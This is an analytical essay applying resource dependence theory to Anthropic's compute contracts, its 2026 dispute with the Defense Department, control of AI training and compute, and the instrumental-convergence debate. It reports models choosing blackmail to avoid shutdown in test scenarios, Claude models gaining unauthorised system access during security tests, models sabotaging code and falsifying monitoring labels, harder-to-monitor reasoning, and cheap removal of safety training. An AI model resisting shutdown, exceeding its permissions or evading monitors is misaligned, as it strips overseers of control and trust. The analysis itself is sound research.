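A supplier can still charge more for future computing power or refuse to sell any. Anthropic must pay the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Its commitments to all suppliers total roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

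Anthropic does have alternatives. Its minimum purchases from Google and Amazon are each less than a seventh of its total commitments, a much smaller share than Microsoft has of OpenAI's largest cloud contracts. These figures understate Google's importance, because Anthropic has also ordered computing capacity from other suppliers that runs on Google's chips. Claude runs on several makers' chips, so Anthropic can move work between suppliers. Its share sale raised about $117 billion, enough to pay its bills for some time without new investors.

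SpaceXAI is probably the supplier of computing capacity that Anthropic could lose most easily. It is Elon Musk's company and makes the competing Grok models. Anthropic expected to spend about $3.1 billion a month there once all the capacity arrived in December 2026. After early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, alongside competing models. Anthropic pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

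The need for revenue can influence Anthropic even if no supplier demands anything, much as sales forecasts influenced Seagate. Anthropic must make minimum payments even in a bad year, and Google can defer financing if growth disappoints, so managers have a strong reason to choose projects that will sell. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, but companies write these documents to sell shares, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do.

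### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). It also gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to the same amount.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on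 the 26th.

The government then went well beyond ending the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. On 6 March the department ordered that Claude be removed from its systems within 180 days.

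The government's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses a tool. Congress, the courts and elected officials already limit what the military may do, and a supplier's contract would add restrictions that no voter had approved. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. If so, Anthropic would have given up little by accepting the general clause, while the exceptions could have left officers arguing with a supplier over definitions during an operation.

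Officials also doubted whether they could rely on Claude. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael noted that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made him doubt that the company would keep its software working. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. An army that depends on a supplier's software has good reason to worry that the supplier might disable it, even if the supplier means well.

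Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch, and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. He also warned that AI could combine scattered, legally obtained data into detailed pictures of Americans' lives, and that the law had not caught up with this. If the department had no plans for either use, the exceptions would have made little difference to it. The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, but chose a rarely used security law instead.

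### Two courts and a divided result

The government had relied on two laws, which different courts review. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the measures before her were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocks them, including the ban on unrelated business with contractors, but leaves the department free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

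On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, and did not question Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

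On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, but the request was still pending in late November. At the start of December, the surviving label still kept Claude out of the department's systems and barred contractors from using it on defence contracts.

Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI, another rival, had already accepted the department's general terms. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Other suppliers therefore have more reason to comply than the size of their contracts suggests.

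### Applying the conditions for compliance

Anthropic knew what the department wanted and could have agreed by signing a contract. These facts meet two of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for outside control, but the evidence on the other conditions is more mixed.

The department's own spending mattered little to Anthropic. Even if it had paid the full $200 million in the first half of 2026, that would have been about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion. The ban on dealing with defence contractors was a far greater threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Full enforcement could have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power. The department had influence over the companies that controlled this resource, although it did not control the resource directly.

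Both sides had alternatives. Anthropic had many commercial customers, and the department could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI. However, the 180 days allowed for removing Claude suggest the department could not replace it immediately. Amodei also said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to drop its limits. The department would have had little reason to make that threat if it could easily have switched suppliers.

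The department could easily see whether Anthropic had signed, but not how future versions of Claude would behave. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic could not easily check what the military did with Claude on classified systems. Poor visibility helped companies leave their share buybacks unfinished, but in this case it gave the department a reason to remove Anthropic as a supplier altogether.

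Anthropic also needed the support of people who favoured refusal. Many of its employees had joined because of its position on safety and could easily find work elsewhere. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the two limits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days of the dispute, so refusing seems to have won some customers. But customers with defence contracts had a reason to leave.

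### Conviction or low dependence

Anthropic's low dependence on the department explains its refusal on 26 February fairly well. It stood to lose a contract worth about 1% of its revenue, while agreeing might have upset its staff and encouraged further demands. A company with no strong views on surveillance or weapons could therefore have made the same choice.

It is less clear why OpenAI chose differently. Its contract was the same size as Anthropic's and its revenue was higher, so it depended on the department no more than Anthropic did. Stronger conviction at Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could pressure from staff and customers who expected Anthropic to stand firm. OpenAI may also have obtained limits close to those Anthropic wanted, in which case the two companies differed less than they appeared to.

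Anthropic's conduct after 27 February is better evidence of conviction, because it kept both limits and sued even though by then it risked much more than one contract. But it may have expected a court to strike down the contractor ban, as Lin eventually did. It could also reasonably have doubted that the government would enforce the ban, because doing so would have disrupted cloud companies that the military relied on.

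Anthropic has been more flexible about resources it needed more. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, although he disliked enriching authoritarian governments. He thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success, but he wanted these investors to hold only financial stakes. Mowshowitz also interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does. Both examples are consistent with a company that keeps to its principles when it can bear the consequences, although neither concerns surveillance or weapons.

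Internal records of what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose would help to separate the two explanations. If they thought that Amazon and Google might have to stop supplying them and refused anyway, low dependence would be a poor explanation. A similar demand from a customer that provided a third of Anthropic's revenue would be a better test. The terms of any settlement with the department will also be informative, especially if Anthropic has begun to lose major commercial customers because of the label by then. If Anthropic dropped the two limits at that point, it would suggest that the company had held to them mainly because its losses had been tolerable.

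## Whether control of compute, data and deployment would set an AI system's objectives

The Defense Department could stop using Claude, but only Anthropic could train it to behave differently. In general, there are three ways to control an AI system, and different parties may hold them:

- Whoever controls the training data and the reward shapes what the system is disposed to do.
- Whoever controls deployment writes its instructions and decides which files, tools and accounts it can use.
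- Whoever controls the compute can stop it.

One company can control compute, data and deployment. Google, for example, trains models, runs them on its own machines and builds products with them. Anthropic controls Claude's training but rents much of its compute, and its business customers write many of Claude's instructions.

An AI system's objective can mean what the system keeps choosing across many situations, as a firm's goal does on the coalition view. Training produces this pattern of choices in stages. A developer first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then trains it on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring method rewards some of the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely.

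### How training differs from bargaining

Control through deployment or compute resembles the outside control that firms face. Walmart can influence a manufacturer by offering or withholding orders because the manufacturer's owners already want profit and its staff already want to keep their jobs. Training, however, can form a system's preferences in the first place, so the developer has no earlier interests to bargain with.

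The closest equivalent to training a model in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory is choosing executives. A bank with a board seat can favour a candidate whose priorities suit the bank, but it has to pick from the people available, whereas a developer can keep adjusting the same model until it scores well.

Under Emerson's rule, a party that doesn't care about a resource doesn't depend on whoever controls it. A calculator needs a battery, but nobody can change its answers by threatening to take the battery out. Similarly, the owner of a data centre can stop an AI system running there, but threatening to do so can influence the system's conduct only if it is disposed to avoid a shutdown. With most firms, the power to cut off a resource brings the power to influence conduct, but with an AI system it may not.

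### The conditions for compliance

Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance lead to different conclusions for a model that runs only on machines its developer owns or rents and for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| Condition | Model on its developer's machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| It needs the resource | Yes | Yes, but a single server may be enough |
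| It knows of the demand | Usually, if the demand is in its instructions | Usually, but whoever runs it writes the instructions |
| It has no alternative source | The model has none, though its developer may | Whoever runs it can choose among many |
| It faces no conflicting demands | No | Fewer, if one person runs it alone |
| Others can see its conduct | Mostly | Only whoever runs it |
| It wants to continue | Uncertain, and training affects it | The same |

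Training doesn't require the second condition at all. Reinforcement learning changes a model whether or not the model can identify what its developer wanted.

The developer, the business that deploys a model and the person using it may also want different things, but the developer can decide in advance whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, rank the company's instructions above those of businesses, and those of businesses above users'. If training makes a model follow such a ranking, conflicting demands give it much less freedom than they give a firm.

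Developers can record everything a hosted model writes, but they can learn less and less from this about why it acts as it does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may be able to enforce a rule by observing what a model does, but they often can't tell from this whether it would follow the rule elsewhere.

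Control over permissions can fail too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because another company's test environment was set up incorrectly. Deployers have to enforce a system's permissions technically, because instructions alone may not stop the system.

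The last condition, wanting to continue, is the least certain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing the goal in their instructions. Theorists of "instrumental convergence" expect similar reasoning from systems with many different goals. In one example after further training, a Claude model concluded that the company's decision was legitimate and that it should comply. The training had apparently weakened the disposition that would make a threat of shutdown effective, although the company was just as able to shut the model down.

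### Whether trained values carry over

We learn much less about an AI system than about a firm by checking whether its conduct continues after the pressure ends. The reward stops when training stops, but the model's weights don't change, so even a very narrow habit will persist. We learn more by testing the model in a situation unlike those it trained on.

A model that behaves well only in familiar situations is somewhat like a firm that is merely accommodating a customer. But the firm's managers know they would prefer to do something else, whereas the model may have no contrary goal and may just have learned behavior that doesn't extend to unfamiliar situations.

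Kutasov and colleagues further trained Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, in several different ways. They measured how often it took an unethical option in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
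| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising, because the model saw about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations and hardly improved. The last row is more important for whether values carry over, because in the advice examples the AI only advises a person who faces the dilemma, whereas in the tests it has to act for itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the rate of misconduct was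 19%.

Test scores could also be misleading. Training on scenarios similar to the tests lowered misconduct in the tests but not in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did not train on such scenarios.

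In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained an earlier stage of a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither set of texts was written to target the test scenarios. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that training can change more than the behaviour it directly rewards. It is weaker evidence of a goal that would persist if training rewarded conflicting behaviour, because the later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward the model for winning by any means and then check whether it still refused to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent cheating under such rewards.

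The values also seemed partly tied to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, and trained models described "Claude's" beliefs somewhat differently from their own. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a roundup of research from 2026, reports that models can also behave differently when they know about monitoring or how a test works.

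In December 2026, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with the earlier study, where the most obvious method did little outside the tests and the more successful ones had to teach reasons, but it suggests that better methods had not solved the problem seven months later.

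Anthropic had used those methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Claude Mythos 5, a later model, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026. Anthropic attributes that incident and the three others partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the incidents do not reliably show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. But a model that had fully adopted its developer's values should not have needed those safeguards to avoid attacking real systems.

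Other developers have similar problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes four case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, or coached whistleblowers.

Evan Hubinger, who took part in the study of Claude Sonnet 4, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about future ones. His view was fairly reasonable, since training seems to give models broadly useful dispositions, but nobody can yet reliably predict how they will behave in new kinds of situations.

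### Compute as a point of control

If training cannot fully settle how a system will behave, the ability to stop it becomes more important. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI through compute, an idea that Tim Hwang had raised in 2018. They argued that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, for four reasons:

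- Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.
- A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it. Data and trained models are files, which people can copy.
- Regulators can count chips and measure how much computing they do.
- Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them.

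Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use compute to see who was developing AI, influence who got to develop it, and enforce rules. For example, chips might carry out a very large training run only after several parties had approved it. Sastry and colleagues did not all agree on which of these ideas were desirable, and some of the ideas still needed basic research.

The United States has since used its control of compute mostly to decide who can have advanced AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters and the largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Export controls have become broader, but they restrict customers and do not require AI systems to have any particular values.

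Chip supply is still highly concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC produced about 90% of the advanced chips made for other companies, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing AI chips for data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

Cen and colleagues used public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to map business ties between AI companies. The best-connected 10% of companies had 85.5% of the ties involving compute and hardware, 84.6% of those involving models, and 71.1% of those involving data. These figures count documented ties, not sales, so they do not measure market share. Cen and colleagues think concentration by revenue would probably be higher.

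A company can dominate chip supply and still be unable to stop a system that is already running. If TSMC refused an order today, a developer would lose chips it had hoped to use later. Nvidia no longer controls most of the chips it has sold. The data centre's operator can cut off a system immediately, which Sastry and colleagues compare to shutting down the servers behind an illegal website. In theory, then, chipmakers and the governments that regulate them hold most of the power over future systems, but whoever runs the machines a system is using now has power over that system.

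Operators may be reluctant to use this power. A cloud company that shuts down a popular model loses revenue and angers customers whose software relies on it. It may also own shares in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Mutual dependence gives the cloud company and the developer a reason to keep the model running, which may be strongest for the most widely used systems.

### Open weights, cheaper inference and disagreement

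Controlling compute gives much less control over an AI system once many people have copies of it. Meta used about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released for download in 2024. At one byte each, the model's 405 billion weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it can run the model. Eight H100s amount to about 1% of the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. A rule aimed at large clusters would therefore not cover a server running a copy of this model.

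People who run an open-weight model can also change it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and co-workers removed much of the safety training from a smaller Llama model for less than $200. Even if a developer keeps its weights private, thieves may steal them and make similar changes. A developer therefore has the most control over a model's training while it has the only copy of the weights.

Inference, or running a trained model, has also become cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. As prices fall, more people can run a model that once needed an expensive data centre.

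These objections are strongest for a single copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that inference for all of a model's users generally takes many times more compute than training did. Someone with one server can run a copied model but cannot serve millions of people with it or run very many copies at once. Control of compute can therefore still limit how much a system does, even if nobody can find and stop every copy.

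Resource holders also disagree. If one cloud company refuses to host a model, a competitor may accept it. American officials could hardly count on China to shut down a Chinese system at their request. Most of the freedom these disagreements create goes to the developer, who can move the system, because the system normally can't move itself. If all the main suppliers and governments agreed, compute would be a much more reliable means of control, but Sastry and colleagues warn that such control could concentrate power and threaten privacy.

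### Whose objectives the system would have

The developer has the most direct influence because it chooses the training examples and rewards. *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Each Claude model has had slightly different character training, and Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models.

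But a developer doesn't write most of the text that a model first learns from. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AIs. The science fiction writers did not intend this and had no bargaining position. Their influence has no good equivalent in resource dependence theory, where a resource holder usually has to want something in order to influence a firm.

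Customers can also affect the reward without making a demand. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter people excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Few of those users would have asked for a model that flattered them, but their ratings changed what the model was disposed to do, much as IBM's lack of interest changed what Seagate built. Unlike IBM's influence on Seagate, the users' influence became part of the model's weights.

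AI systems have also begun to do some of the training. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and found a fix for each. People at Anthropic set the task, so they still decided what counted as an improvement. They would have less control if they also relied on Claude to judge that.

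Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that power over AI lies with those who control finance, infrastructure and access as well as with those who own models. The argument is conceptual and has no new data, but it fits how investors and cloud companies have influenced AI developers' plans. However, these parties can generally affect a system's objectives only through the developer. A cloud company could refuse to host a model unless the developer changed the model's values, but the published terms of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's partnerships mostly concern money, computing capacity and sales.

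A state can use the law to influence an AI system through its developer. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. People who ran the model on their own machines, outside the control of DeepSeek and the Chinese government, found that it still avoided some questions about Chinese politics. At least part of the restriction was therefore in the trained model, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

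DeepSeek may have only been complying with the law, and its managers may have had no interest in the government's values. But a developer that complies by training the model gives it a disposition that can outlast the pressure on the firm. So even if the company is only accommodating the government, the effect on the system can be closer to a change of goals. By contrast, the developer can remove an instruction added at deployment as soon as the government stops asking for it.

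Even the trained disposition lasts only until someone retrains the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer the questions the original avoided. It could do this without permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government because it had the weights and enough compute of its own.

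## Whether AI systems would reduce their dependence as firms do

DeepSeek's R1 could do nothing to stop Perplexity from retraining it. When an outsider tries to change what a firm does, the firm can resist by finding other customers, lobbying or merging. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to resist too, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. They call gaining resources and avoiding interference instrumental goals, and they use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals would share these instrumental ones.

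### Why unlike goals might lead to the same means

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose designers had asked it only to play chess. He argued that it would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It would also steal resources and break into other machines to copy itself.

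Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that intelligence does not determine a system's goals. A very intelligent system could have counting grains of sand as its only goal. Bostrom listed several things that would still be useful to it: survival, keeping its present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. A system built to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that there were 32, as long as checking did not require giving up anything it valued.

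Bostrom also gave some qualifications that matter when comparing AI systems with firms. Resources may be worth less than what an agent gives up to get them, and rivals of similar strength may already have taken them. An agent might also change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They described an agent's goal by a reward function, which gives a number to every state the agent can be in. An optimal agent acts to collect the most reward. They asked how many reward functions would make a particular choice optimal.

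Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay for good in whichever it prefers. The three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3, in some order. If the agent cares only about the long run, its best choices are these:

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
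| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four cases out of six because the room contains two of the three places where the highest reward might be. The agent places no special value on staying switched on. If the room contained ten such places, with one still outside, entering would be best in 10 cases out of 11.

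Turner and colleagues measured power as roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state scores 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between A and B scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

Their main results do not need rewards to be random in this way. They considered the different ways of shuffling any reward function's values among the states. Under certain conditions, if one option leads to everything a second option does and more, once the labels on the states are ignored, at least as many shuffles favour the first option as the second. They concluded that agents maximising their average reward over the long run would tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

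### What the counting leaves out

The theorems apply to optimal agents in finite settings, and they give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight. Developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swap the values he places on these two acts, he prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values among the options make him prefer a crime. But the longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he did not get his values by shuffling.

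Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles favour going there, so developers could make agents safe simply by offering it to them. A clever agent would more likely see that Dreamland is hardly different from being off. If so, the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it.

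Two later papers extend the theorems towards real systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They required only that its decision procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect it towards many different outcomes.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered a trained agent that could be shut down in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could remain would not change any reward it received in training, so the training rewards don't determine which of the two it will prefer. This partly answers Thorstad, because an agent's values may be undetermined in the situations that matter even if nobody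 chose them at random. But the result depends on further assumptions, and it doesn't show which state a particular system will prefer.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepted random desires for the sake of argument and still found less convergence than Bostrom had. He allowed the agent to care about how it reaches a result as well as about the result. Such an agent would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or resources. (On keeping desires, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in 2025, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

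In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to want any of them most, there is a 90% chance that it will wait on the first day. But a bias towards more choices can be dangerous to the agent. If it can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and surviving a round gives it the same choice again, an agent with random desires would often be more likely to play than to take the safe option.

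Both philosophers also distinguish what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but doesn't plan to spend his life trying to become one. Thorstad adds that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity, just as wanting a salary is very different from robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not want to destroy every competitor, because it may care at least a little about people in other countries.

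Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He proves that some kinds of power are convergent goals for agents that maximise expected utility. But he also shows that many options cannot be ranked by power until we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two kinds of influence over them:

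| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome and leave an equal chance of the other three | Raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance and leave the others at 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular outcome | Succeeds 100% of the time | Succeeds 83% of the time |
| Get one particular outcome | Succeeds 33% of the time | Succeeds 50% of the time |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out disasters, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of getting the one thing it values. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks. It would predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

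Experiments so far suggest that language models have a weak tendency to reduce their dependence. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten models on tasks where they could break instructions to avoid shutdown or acquire resources. Across 1,680 runs, models did so relatively rarely, and not necessarily because they were planning against people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines the open model OLMo-3 at different stages of reinforcement learning, treats instrumental convergence as conditional. It argues that the philosophers' objections leave the safety concern in place but change what evidence has to show.

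### How well firms fit the argument

Firms and other organisations offer a partial test, because they have different purposes and can reason about how to achieve them. The Tennessee Valley Authority wanted to develop a poor region, Quantum wanted to sell disk drives, and OpenAI wanted AGI to benefit humanity. All of them looked for money, allies or customers. OpenAI is an especially good example because its goal was unusual, yet it soon led to the very common instrumental goal of raising money, in this case billions of dollars.

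However, the general tendency is weak. Drees and Heugens's meta-analysis found links of only 0.07 to 0.15 between dependence and firms' efforts to manage it. We would expect this from Tarsney's argument, since firms have many rivals and seldom come close to absolute power.

Firms also give up autonomy to get resources, as OpenAI did when it took Microsoft's money. An AI system might have instrumental reasons to want both resources and freedom from interference, but the convergence argument does not establish which it would choose if it could not have both. A firm close to bankruptcy may accept an investor's control because it mainly wants to survive, while a firm with plenty of cash and an ambitious project may refuse the same offer. Both are pursuing power in some sense, but an outsider who didn't know their circumstances could not predict which would accept.

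The most dependent firms are often the least able to escape, since a much stronger partner has little reason to agree to a merger. An AI system on its developer's machines is in an even weaker position. It owns nothing and cannot legally take its business elsewhere, but it can offer its work. If a company came to rely on one system for most of its programming, shutting that system down would be very costly. By Emerson's rule, the system would then have some power over the company, even if it never sought any. The company could reduce that power by keeping a second system ready, as a carmaker might keep a second supplier.

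Escaping one dependence usually creates another. OpenAI is no longer tied to a single cloud company, but it has now committed to large purchases from several. An AI system that copied itself to a rented server would depend on the server's owner and on whoever paid the bill, which is one reason control of compute remains useful. The conduct of firms is very weak evidence of what a system would do if it could run its own power stations and chip factories without human help, because no firm has ever been that independent.

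### Why firms seek autonomy

How far the comparison applies to AI also depends on why firms seek autonomy. They may seek it because it serves their goals, because their managers want it for themselves, or because competition has removed the firms that failed to secure what they needed. Only the first reason, which is the one in Omohundro's argument, carries over directly to AI.

Some evidence suggests that managers' self-interest helps explain why firms seek autonomy. Companies with powerful chief executives bought back fewer of the shares they had promised to buy, which left more cash under the chief executive's control. But the difference was small, and owners may want the power that mergers bring as much as managers do. A better test would compare firms run by their owners with firms run by hired managers. If owner-run firms seek just as much autonomy, managers' self-interest is unlikely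 to be the main cause.

An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but it might imitate people who do because it learns from their writing. A model that resists shutdown may be copying a character who fears death, or it may have worked out that survival would serve its goal. These causes call for different remedies. Better examples in training might remove an imitated fear, but a system that resists because of its own reasoning could reach the same conclusion again in a new situation.

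Competition can make surviving firms look purposeful even if nobody planned what they did. Anyone who studied only the few surviving disk-drive makers would find firms that had secured customers and capital, whatever their managers had intended. Omohundro points out that competitors can punish only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, whereas a system that could examine and improve its own design would also fix those that nobody had exploited yet. If he is right, and competition is the main reason firms seek autonomy, then judging by firms may lead us to underestimate what such a system would do.

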